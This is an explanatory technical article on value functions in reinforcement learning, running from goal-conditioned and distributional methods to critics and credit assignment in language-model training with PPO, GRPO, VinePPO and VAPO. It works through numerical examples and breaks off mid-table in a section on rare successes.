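Suppose a delivery robot needs to know whether its battery will last until it reaches the charger. The signal is the energy used on each step, the policy is to drive to the charger, and γ is 1 everywhere except at the charger, where it is 0. If the next step uses 2 units and leads with equal probability to a corridor with a value of 5 or a ramp with a value of 9, the robot needs 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 9 units on average. This prediction doesn't depend on the reward for delivering parcels. The robot can learn it while delivering parcels, from the steps on which it happens to move as the charger policy would. Learning about one policy while following another is called off-policy learning.

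In 2011 Sutton and colleagues proposed Horde, an architecture that learns many general value functions in parallel from a robot's stream of sensor readings. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says Horde can predict the values of many sensors and learn policies that maximise them, using a fixed amount of computing time and memory per step. The survey also lists a terminal reward, a number the agent adds once when the sum stops. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012), a follow-up study using robots, notes that Horde can run in real time but that no experiments had yet tested how well it learns at scale.

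### One value function for many goals

If the signal is 1 when the agent reaches a place g and the sum stops there, the general value function is the probability of reaching g. A goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) takes the goal as a second input, so one function covers every goal. The idea goes back at least to Leslie Kaelbling's *Learning to achieve goals* (1993). A building with 1,000 positions has a million pairs of start and goal, so storing the values in a table soon becomes impractical. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues proposed training a single network on both inputs, so that experience with one goal improves the predictions for similar goals.

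*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024) tested an extension of this method on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The training goals were 30 pellets chosen at random from across the maze, and the test goals were the other 120. The predicted values for the unseen pellets were accurate, and following them worked about as well as following the true values. Because the training pellets were spread across the same maze, this is evidence that the method generalises to new goals in a familiar place, but not that it generalises to new places.

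Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, use a slightly different definition:

Q(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(Sₜ = g | s, a),

where the sum runs over all future times t. This is the probability of finding the agent at g if one stops the clock at a random moment, with a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches g after three steps and stays there has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. An agent that passes through g once and never returns has a value of only 0.07. The definition therefore favours reaching the goal early and remaining there. In continuous spaces, where an agent never hits a point exactly, a probability density takes the place of the probability.

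### Learning to reach goals by comparison

A network can estimate this quantity without receiving any reward. Eysenbach and colleagues developed the approach in *C-Learning* (2021) and *Contrastive learning as goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* (2022). The training program picks a state and action from a past attempt, together with a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt. It mixes this later state with states from other attempts, and the network has to pick out the real continuation. It gives each candidate a score, and its probability for candidate i is

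exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ).

Suppose the door accounts for 10 per cent of all states in the data, but 40 per cent of the robot's later states after it turns right in the hall. The door is then four times as common as usual, a ratio of 4. If the other candidate is the kitchen, with a ratio of 0.5 after a right turn, the door is the real continuation with probability 4/(4 + 0.5), or 89 per cent. The network predicts best if its score for each candidate is the logarithm of that candidate's ratio. For a fixed goal, the 10 per cent is the same for every action, so an action with a higher ratio is more likely to lead to the goal. If the program also chooses how far ahead to pick later states according to the discount factor, the 40 per cent is the Q defined above, for the behaviour that produced the data.

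Adding the same amount to all the scores for a given state and action leaves the probabilities unchanged but would distort comparisons between actions, so Wang and colleagues include a small penalty in training that limits such shifts. A second network, the policy, learns to choose actions with high scores for whatever goal it receives. As the policy improves, it produces better data for the comparisons.

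The method needs no designed reward because each attempt shows which states followed which actions, even when the agent misses its intended goal. But people still decide what counts as a goal. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a fixed mapping extracts the relevant part of the state, and an evaluation program checks whether the agent is close enough to the target.

### Deeper networks

Networks for this kind of control problem usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues trained much deeper ones on ten simulated tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each attempt lasted 1,000 steps, and they measured how many of those the agent spent near its goal.

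| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm, pushing (hard) | 171 | 410 |
| Arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11 | 286 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The gains range from 1.8-fold to about 1,000-fold, but the largest are on tasks where the small network scored almost nothing. In the big maze, the humanoid still spent only 6 per cent of its time near the goal.

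Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked upright. With 256 it learned to vault over the wall of the U-shaped maze. Results in that maze were still improving at 1,024 layers, but training became unstable at that depth, so the researchers had to keep the policy network at 512. A training run took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

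The value estimates help explain the improvement. In one maze, the ant must first move away from its goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even on the wrong side of the wall, while the 64-layer network's values followed the path through the maze. To separate this effect from that of better data, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, which a third network had collected. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the collector was also deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow, so the extra layers could not make up for places the collector had never explored.

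The deep networks outperformed five other methods on eight of the ten tasks. In the two humanoid mazes, they did no better than soft actor-critic, a standard method based on temporal-difference learning. Temporal-difference methods gained nothing from more than four layers. Depth also did not reliably help when the agent learned from a fixed set of past attempts. In two of three such tests, performance fell sharply as depth increased from 4 to 64 layers.

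### Summaries other than the average

All the value functions so far are averages. A user might care instead about the median of the return, its variance or the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) examines which summaries dynamic programming can handle exactly in undiscounted tasks of limited length.

For a fixed policy it can handle quite a few. The variance, for example, requires two numbers per state, the average return V and the average squared return M. The second has its own recursion,

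M(s) = E[R² + 2R·V(S′) + M(S′)],

where R is the next reward and S′ the next state, and the variance is M − V².

Finding the best policy is harder, because dynamic programming chooses the action in each state separately. Marthe and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer only if the summary has two properties:

- Independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions: mixing two returns with the same third possibility must not reverse their order.
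- Translation: adding the same amount to both returns must not reverse their order.

Among continuous summaries, only the average and the exponential utilities have both properties, apart from summaries that produce the same rankings. An exponential utility has the form

U(G) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

where a negative λ expresses caution. With λ = −0.2, a 50 per cent chance of 11 is worth about 2.94. The agent can store this one number for the state and treat it, in earlier states, as if it were a certain return of 2.94. For other continuous summaries no such number exists, and Marthe and colleagues show that storing the whole distribution of returns for each state does not help either.

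The median lacks independence. Suppose an attempt fails at the outset with probability 0.4 and earns nothing. Otherwise the agent chooses between a certain 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. At the moment of choice, the gamble has the higher median, 10 against 5. From the start, however, the gamble pays 10 in only 36 per cent of attempts, so its median is 0, while the certain option still has a median of 5. An agent that stores the median for each state takes the gamble and gets the worse policy. Recording past rewards does not help, because the agent has earned nothing before it chooses, and the better choice depends on the chance of an early failure that the agent has already avoided.

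A variance penalty has the same problem. Under the earlier score, the average minus four times the variance, a certain total of 1 beats a coin toss between 1 and 2. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a total of 1 or to a state where the agent chooses between 1 and 2. From that state, 2 scores higher, but for the whole attempt the agent should choose 1, because that makes the total certain.

Both problems have a workaround. A policy has a median of at least T if it earns T or more in at least half of its attempts. The designer can pick a target T, treat a return of at least T as success, find the highest possible success rate, and repeat for other targets. In the example, the best success rate is 0.36 for a target of 10 and 0.6 for a target of 5, so the best possible median is 5. The variance is the smallest average squared distance between the return G and any fixed number x, so the agent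 can maximise the average of G − 4(G − x)² for each x, and the designer can pick the x with the highest result. Each round maximises an ordinary average, as long as the state includes the total earned so far.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) develop this use of a running total, which they call stock. Their method stores a distribution of returns for each combination of state and stock. In tasks of limited length without discounting, it can optimise the average of any function of the return. It can also optimise the average of the worst outcomes if the designer chooses a suitable initial stock, an idea they take from Bäuerle and Ott (2011). In the video game Pong, one trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on its initial stock.

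The guarantees are weaker for tasks that can go on forever. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent that can either take a reward of 1, which ends the attempt, or wait and receive nothing. Later rewards are discounted, and the goal is to maximise the probability of a return above 0. Waiting one more step never lowers this probability as long as the agent eventually takes the reward. Waiting is therefore among the best actions at every step, but an agent that always waits never succeeds.

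Storing distributions can also take a lot of memory, since the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Programs therefore keep an approximation, such as a fixed number of quantiles. Marthe and colleagues tested this with 1,000 quantiles on a chain of 70 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1. Their formula gives an upper bound of 2.45 points on the average error in the return, and the measured error was about half that.

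### Even exploration and hidden information

Some goals concern the distribution of states an agent visits. For example, a robot mapping a building might have to spend equal time in rooms A and B. As with the drone that had to serve two villages equally, no fixed reward for each room can make an even split better than every other split.

A reward that changes during training can lead a robot to divide its time evenly between rooms A and B. Let p(s) be the share of time spent in room s, and measure evenness by the entropy −Σ p(s) log p(s), which is highest when the shares are equal. Suppose the first policy spends 90 per cent of its time in A. The designer then sets the reward for each room to −log p(s), which is about 0.11 for A and 2.30 for B. The best policy for this reward stays in B. This policy is also uneven, but a robot that uses the first policy five times in nine and the second four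 times in nine divides its time equally. Each round of training is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with its own value function. Marthe and colleagues mention research by Hazan and colleagues (2019) that works with the distribution of visited states in a similar way.

Hidden information causes a different difficulty. Suppose one of two doors is locked and the robot can't see which. It can try a door, which works half the time, or first use a step to read a sign that is right 80 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9, reading first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the robot doesn't move when it reads the sign, so a table with one value per position has the same entry before and after, and reading appears to use a step for no gain.

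The Bellman equation holds again if the state includes the robot's belief. This belief is the probability b that the left door is open, which is 0.5 before the robot reads the sign and 0.8 or 0.2 afterwards. Tracking beliefs takes a lot of computation in larger problems. If the robot is unsure which of 20 doors is open, its belief consists of 19 independent numbers. To update them, the robot also needs to know how reliable its evidence is.

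### Predicting events instead of rewards

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose to give up rewards and predict which events an agent can bring about. The designer supplies two functions. One, f(s, a), is the probability that a step achieves the goal, and the other, c(s, a), is the probability that it breaks no constraint. The best chance of achieving the goal without breaking a constraint is then

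κ(s) = maxₐ [f(s, a)c(s, a) + (1 − f(s, a))c(s, a) Σ p(s′ | s, a)κ(s′)].

This equation has the form of a value function, although Ringstrom and Schrater contrast κ with one. For a given policy, the signal is fc and the probability of continuing is (1 − f)c. The task of reaching an exit without falling into a pit has the same construction, and κ is the value under a success-or-failure reward.

The proposal adds two things to this. First, if several actions give the same chance of success, the agent takes the one that succeeds soonest. Because time only breaks ties, the delivery robot would always prefer the safe route to the shortcut, however much longer it took. A single summed reward cannot in general express this strict priority of reliability over speed. The drawback is that the agent would accept any delay for the slightest gain in reliability, and Ringstrom and Schrater themselves say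 that their equations can lead to overly cautious policies.

Second, the agent records where and when each policy ends, with separate probabilities for success and failure. These records can be chained. Leaving out the times, the probability of ending in state z after policy 1 and then policy 2 is

P(z | s) = Σ P₂(z | y)P₁(y | s),

where y runs over the states in which policy 1 might end.

### Do value functions combine poorly?

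Ringstrom and Schrater argue that value functions can't be joined in this way. Suppose a robot must get a key and then reach the front door, and there is one key in the hall and another in the garden. Its policy for getting a key ends in the hall with probability 0.5 and in the garden with probability 0.4, so its value is 0.9. The robot then reaches the door with probability 0.8 from the hall and 0.25 from the garden. Its overall chance is

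0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5.

The value of 0.9 is not enough to work out the overall chance. A policy that got a key nine times in ten and always ended in the hall would have the same value, but its overall chance would be 0.72. So the criticism is correct if the agent has stored only one number per state for each task.

That claim does not hold for general value functions, because the probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 are themselves general value functions. The first has a signal of 1 for ending in the hall, and the second has a signal of 1 for ending in the garden. The agent could also use the value of the second task, 0.8 from the hall or 0.25 from the garden, as the terminal reward of the first task and obtain the combined value of 0.5 directly. It would have to repeat that calculation whenever the second task changed, whereas it can reuse a record of where the first task ends.

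Even a full record does not show whether the first policy was the right one. Suppose another policy always heads for the hall and gets a key there with probability 0.7. It is less likely to get a key but better overall, since 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Ringstrom and Schrater deal with this by preparing a separate policy for each end point and searching through sequences of these policies.

If the policy is fixed, the value of a sum of two rewards is the sum of their values. The values of the best policies usually do not add up, because each assumes that the agent pursues only one of the rewards. For example, at a fork with a reward of 1 on each side, the values of the two tasks add up to 2, but an agent that can go only one way gets 1. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) splits a task into parts with simpler value functions and accepts some loss of optimality to learn faster.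 Ringstrom and Schrater concede that ordinary value functions carry all the necessary information in shortest-path problems without chance, where the value is the length of the route and lengths can be added.

Their own method has to search through many sequences of policies. In one example, an agent must complete a three-stage job ten times to earn the price of a ticket. With three policies to choose from at each stage, there are 3³⁰ sequences, or about 200 trillion. Treating the whole job as a fourth option reduces this to 4¹⁰, or about a million.

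The demonstrations use small simulated worlds whose transition probabilities the agent already knows, and Ringstrom and Schrater do not compare the method with agents that learn value functions. In the largest example, a honey badger has to collect honey, flowers and a key without dying of thirst, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.3. The plan is a fixed sequence of policies, and Ringstrom and Schrater leave open how to compute plans that adapt to chance events.

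## What does a value function add when only the final result is rewarded?

A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before a program checks its answer. If a proof attempt with a thousand decisions fails, the reward of 0 does not show which decision was wrong, and the other 999 may have been sound. Working out how much each decision contributed to the result is the credit-assignment problem.

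In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how a language model's chance of solving competition mathematics problems changed from one step of its reasoning to the next. Most steps hardly changed it. In one solution, the whole improvement came from a single step, after which the model always reached the right answer.

### Dividing the verdict among the steps

Suppose a model starts with a 30 per cent chance of proving a theorem. It finds a useful lemma, then divides by a quantity that may be zero, and finally writes a conclusion that the proof checker rejects. A value function estimates the chance of success at each of these steps.

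| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds a useful lemma | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| divides by a possible zero | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| writes the conclusion | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The changes add up to −0.3, which is the outcome, 0, minus the first prediction, 0.3. This holds for every attempt, because the predictions in between cancel:

Σ [V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)] = R − V(S₀),

where R is the final reward and also serves as the value of the finished attempt. The equation holds even if the predictions are wrong. A poor value function that predicted 0.3 right up to the verdict would put the whole −0.3 on the last step. The total is therefore always correct, but its division among the steps is only as good as the predictions.

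The advantage of an action is the amount by which it beats the policy's average behaviour in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

When a model writes text, the next state is the old text plus the new word, so the advantage equals the change in value. The two can differ when the next state also depends on chance. The delivery robot that tosses a coin to choose its route has a value of 0.7 at the start. The shortcut works six times in ten, so taking it has an advantage of −0.1, which means it is a worse choice than average. If the robot gets lucky on the shortcut, the value still rises by 0.3.

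An actor-critic method trains two networks together, an actor (the policy) that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. After a batch of attempts, the training program uses the critic to calculate advantages. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then moves the critic's predictions towards the results. The most common version for language models is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how much one update can change an action's probability.

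The program can rely on the critic to a greater or lesser extent. At one extreme, it credits each step with the change in value, as in the table. At the other, it uses the critic only as a baseline and credits each step with the final reward minus the value before the step. A setting λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …,

where δₜ is the change in value at step t, plus any reward received there, without discounting. In the failed proof, the steps get the following credit.

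| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds a useful lemma | +0.4 | −0.26 | −0.3 |
| divides by a possible zero | −0.6 | −0.70 | −0.7 |
| writes the conclusion | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.1 |

With λ = 1, the lemma gets 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 credit in a failed attempt, although it was a good step. But seven in ten attempts that reach this point succeed, and in those the lemma gets 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. Its average credit is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.4, the same as with λ = 0.

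Judging a step by final results alone is right on average but noisy, as in Monte Carlo estimation. To detect the lemma's effect of 0.4 at two standard errors, a program needs about five attempts that contain the lemma. For a step that raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.31, it needs about 8,600, whereas an exact value function would show the 0.01 difference at once. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) makes the general point that, without labels for single steps, the only evidence about a step is the difference it makes to the distribution of outcomes.

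### Values in chess and Go

In a board game, a value function can also help choose the next move. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a position that leads to a win half the time, a draw 30 per cent of the time and a loss 20 per cent of the time has a value of 0.3. A value network can learn these values from finished games alone, because each game's result serves as a target for every position in that game.

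With a value function, a program that looks ahead can stop after a few moves and use the predicted value instead of searching the rest of the game. Suppose the program is choosing between two moves, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The replies to the first move lead to positions worth 0.9 and −0.2, and the replies to the second lead to positions worth 0.4 and 0.3. Against a strong opponent, the second move is better because its worst case is 0.3 rather than −0.2. Without a value function, the program would have to follow every line of play to the end of the game to compare the two moves.

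DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) combined a policy, trained on expert moves and games against itself, with a value network that predicted the outcome of the game. According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, the program chose its moves by a tree search guided by the value network and simulated continuations. AlphaZero (2017) also trained its policy on the results of the search, so the policy learned to propose moves that had previously required a search to find. This gave the next search a better starting point.

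These games suit the method well because the rules are exact, the result is beyond dispute, and a program can return to any position and try another continuation. A language model can also return to any unfinished answer and continue it differently.

### Why language-model training dropped the critic

For a language model, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. Each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The verifier gives a reward only at the last token.

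*DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for doing without a critic. First, the critic is usually about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that the critic for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 gigabytes, including the memory needed to update it. Second, the critic has to be accurate at every token, but the only score arrives at the end.

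The method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced instead is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. Each answer gets a reward. This came from a learned reward model in *DeepSeekMath*, but a success-or-failure reward works in the same way.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
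4. Every token of an answer gets the resulting number as its advantage, and the program updates the model much as PPO does.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The scores always add up to zero, so an attempt's weight depends on how unusual its result is.

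| Successes in eight attempts | Score of a success | Score of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts fail, their rewards don't differ and the group teaches the model nothing.

GRPO still estimates the value of the starting state, because the group's average reward estimates the model's chance of success before it starts writing. It doesn't estimate the values of later states. If the failed proof were one of the six failures, the lemma and the division by zero would both get a score of −0.58. The model can still learn that the lemma is useful, but only because similar lemmas appear more often in successful answers than in failed ones.

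### Restoring values for single steps

Simple methods such as GRPO performed well, which seemed to contradict the principle that credit assignment matters. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspected that PPO's critic was too inaccurate to show what accurate values could do. To test this, they developed VinePPO, which replaces the critic with direct measurement. It has the model write nine new continuations from each step of an answer and uses the share that succeed as the value at that point. The model does not train on these continuations.

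The experiments used models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school problems). VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods with both models on both sets, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder set. It reached PPO's best accuracy with 9 times fewer updates for the small model and 2.8 times fewer for the large one. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one, but the total time to reach that accuracy fell by factors of 3.0 and 1.5.

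The comparison with PPO is fair because the VinePPO and PPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, and the researchers had tuned the other settings for PPO. The comparison with GRPO is less fair because VinePPO's extra continuations did not count towards the 64 attempts per question that every method trained on.

To check the critic, the researchers measured the true value of many steps with 256 continuations each. PPO's critic came within 0.05 of the true value in at most 65 per cent of cases, compared with 70 to 90 per cent for VinePPO. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the critic did little better than chance for most of the training. Yet it scored well, at 0.7 to 0.9, on the usual measure of quality, which is the share of the variation in results that a critic explains. A critic can do well on that measure by telling easy questions from hard ones, but this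 doesn't help to choose between two steps of the same answer.

VinePPO's estimates are imprecise when the outcome is uncertain. With nine continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.17, and even the closest possible estimates, 4/9 and 5/9, miss by more than 0.05. Its high accuracy therefore depends on most steps having a value near 0 or 1. Measuring the values also takes about a hundred times as much text for an answer ten times as long, because there are ten times as many steps and the average continuation is ten times as long. The answers in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens, and current reasoning models often write far more.

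For long answers, a learned critic would take less compute, if it worked. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that plain PPO made a model's answers shorter and worse almost from the start, and traced this to two common settings.

The first problem was the critic's starting point. Developers often start with a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score complete answers and gives low scores to incomplete ones. The critic's predictions therefore rise as an answer grows, even if the chance of success does not. Early tokens get the most credit for this false rise, and the researchers argue that this pushes the policy towards short answers. To correct this, they train the critic on finished answers from a fixed policy before they start training the policy.

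The second was the usual λ of 0.95. When the critic is trained with this setting, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5 per cent with each token back from the end, so only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, reaches a token 100 places before the end. The critic then learns almost entirely from its own predictions. The researchers set λ to 1 for the critic and kept 0.95 for the policy. With both fixes, the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

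In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added five more changes. One adjusts the policy's λ to the answer's length l, using λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l), which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and reported its average score over 32 attempts at the 2024 AIME after training. DAPO, in the table, is a refinement of GRPO and, like GRPO, has no critic.

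| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting λ to length | 45 |
| VAPO without the wider limit on raising probabilities | 46 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |

A badly trained critic is clearly worse than none, since the versions that scored 5, 11 and 33 points all fall far below GRPO. The benefit of a good critic is harder to measure, because the scores for GRPO and DAPO are previously published ones and four of VAPO's seven changes have nothing to do with values, such as the wider limit on raising probabilities, which comes from DAPO. Without the extra imitation of correct answers, VAPO's lead over DAPO shrinks from 10 points to 4, on an exam of 30 questions. Yue and colleagues also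 mention Open-Reasoner-Zero, another method with a critic, which only matched GRPO and DAPO. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) raises theoretical doubts about whether such a critic can be accurate enough and whether the results carry over to unfamiliar problems.

### Rewards for correct steps

Another way to help the model is process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. According to *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), Lightman and colleagues showed in 2023 that process supervision worked significantly better for training reward models for mathematics. That result is about models that judge solutions, not models that produce them. Process supervision can also catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Its main drawback is the cost of having people mark every step.

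A value function estimates the chance of success, which is different from marking whether a step is correct. For example, a true but irrelevant identity deserves full marks but leaves the chance of success unchanged. An error that the model will correct two lines later gets a mark of 0 but hardly lowers that chance.

To avoid paying people to label steps, several groups have a model continue from each step, as VinePPO does, and use the success rate as that step's reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this can lead to a bad policy. The success rate after a step is its Q-value, and summing Q-values rewards the agent repeatedly for the same chance of success. Summing advantages instead avoids this problem.

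Suppose a model can start a proof with a routine method, which succeeds 60% of the time, or with an unusual one. One continuation of the unusual start always works, but the reference model, whose success rates serve as rewards, never produces it. The reference model always starts with the routine method, so its value at the start is 0.6.

| Route | True chance of success | Sum of Qs | Sum of advantages |
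|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Unusual, continued correctly | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Qs chooses the routine method. The sum of advantages always equals the true chance of success minus 0.6, so it ranks the routes correctly. Jia and colleagues prove that maximising the sum of advantages leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever reference policy the advantages come from. The agent has to consider the whole sum, because the unusual start looks bad until the second step.

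### When a final verdict is nearly enough

Jia and colleagues also ask how much an agent loses if its data contain only final results. The agent must learn from a record of n attempts by one policy, each H steps long, and cannot make new ones. Each step has a Markov reward, but the record contains only the sum for each attempt. The agent searches N candidate reward functions for the one whose sums best fit the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards and can apply any method that needs them.

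If the true reward function is among the candidates, then with probability 1 − δ the error in the predicted return of a policy is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C log(N/δ)/n).

C measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in a state to how often the data contain that state and action. Standard guarantees for learning from step rewards also depend on C, so learning from final totals is as good as learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow with a power of H.

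Totals can reveal the rewards of single steps, even though errors in the estimates could cancel out. Suppose the estimated rewards are off by +0.3 or −0.3 in the first half of an attempt, depending on the route, and likewise in the second half. If every +0.3 were paired with a −0.3, the totals would be correct and the errors would go unnoticed. But if all routes pass through the same midpoint, and what follows does not depend on what came before, the record contains all four combinations. In two of them the total is off by 0.6, which exposes the error. If the first half is always 0.3 too high and the second always 0.3 too low, the error can't be detected from the data, but it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

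The argument relies on different attempts passing through the same states. For example, suppose an agent always passes 20 junctions in the same order, whichever way it turns, and the data were collected by tossing a coin at each junction. A policy that always turns left then has C = 2, because half of the recorded turns at each junction are left turns. The complete sequence of 20 left turns is about a million times rarer in the data than under the policy, but the theorem does not require the data to contain it.

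In a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so once two answers differ, they never reach the same state again. C then counts complete sequences, and in the same example it rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of preference training for language models. The guarantee still holds but becomes too weak to be useful. Step rewards would not solve this problem, because their guarantees use the same C.

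The theorem has other limits. The number of attempts in its formula grows with H³, which is a million for 100 steps, although this is an upper bound and fewer may be enough. The theorem also does not cover agents that collect new data as they learn. In a success-or-failure task, the hidden step rewards are 0 until the last step, so revealing them would add nothing. A teacher who marks each line of a proof supplies information that is not part of the reward, and the theorem does not measure how much those marks help.

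*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) addresses this last case. It compares training a learner on marks for every step with training it on marks for final answers only, measuring how well the learner can then judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. It aims to complete the theory of when the step marks help. One of its examples is a legal analysis with 12 steps. If a final verdict counts as one mark, just as a step does, 1,200 marks are enough for either 1,200 final verdicts or 100 fully marked chains. *The Critical Horizon* also considers a compromise in which the learner sees a mark only at every kth step.

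### Sutskever's case for early feedback

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that value functions will become important again. He called current training naive because a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a grade, which is then used as the training signal for every step. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, he said, a model that finds an approach unpromising after a thousand steps could learn from this immediately, long before it has a solution to submit.

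Patel objected that a mapping from unfinished reasoning to a value might be hard to learn, an argument he attributed to the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. He added that a programmer may start with a wrong idea, go back and change it. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. A value is by definition the chance of eventual success, so it already accounts for later corrections. The difficulty is in estimating it. PPO's near-random choice among five steps shows this difficulty, but the rise from 5.6 to 49.0 supports Sutskever, because it came from changes to how the critic learned.

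He also said that a system without a value function could do everything that a system with one can, "just more slowly". The arithmetic of the failed proof is consistent with this, since the final result gives the right credit on average. But needing 8,600 attempts for a single small improvement may be too slow to be practical. Sutskever thought a more fundamental problem was that models generalise much worse than people.

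The experiments do not yet test his main point about learning before an attempt is over. VinePPO gets its values by finishing attempts, and the critics in the two ByteDance studies learn from completed answers. A model that gave up whenever its critic predicted failure would save time on attempts that were going to fail. But if the critic was wrong, the model would abandon a promising approach and never collect the result that could correct the prediction.

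## How can an agent learn when success is rare?

Suppose a lock has 20 levers, each of which can be set up or down, and only one combination opens it. The agent sets the levers one after another and can't move a lever again until the next attempt. It earns 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. This reward fully specifies the task, but an agent that sets the levers at random has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of opening the lock on each attempt, so it needs about a million attempts on average to earn its first reward. With 40 levers, it needs about a trillion.

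The lock is hard to open both because it has many levers and because a failed attempt doesn't show which ones are set correctly. An attempt with 19 correct levers earns the same 0 as an attempt with none. If each lever clicked when the agent set it correctly, the agent could open the lock on its second attempt by reversing every lever that didn't click.

Prior knowledge also makes a large difference. An agent that sets each lever correctly 75 per cent of the time opens the lock about once in 315 attempts, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time opens it about once in 8.

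### How little a verdict can teach

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1 per cent. A success is then a surprise worth 6.6 bits, whereas a failure, which was almost certain anyway, is worth 0.014. The combination of the lock amounts to 20 bits, and the verdict on the first random attempt supplies about 0.00002 of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, accordingly places training on verifiable rewards close to the problem of estimating rare events.

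Methods such as GRPO have a further difficulty, because they learn nothing from a group of attempts whose verdicts all agree. A group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 6% |
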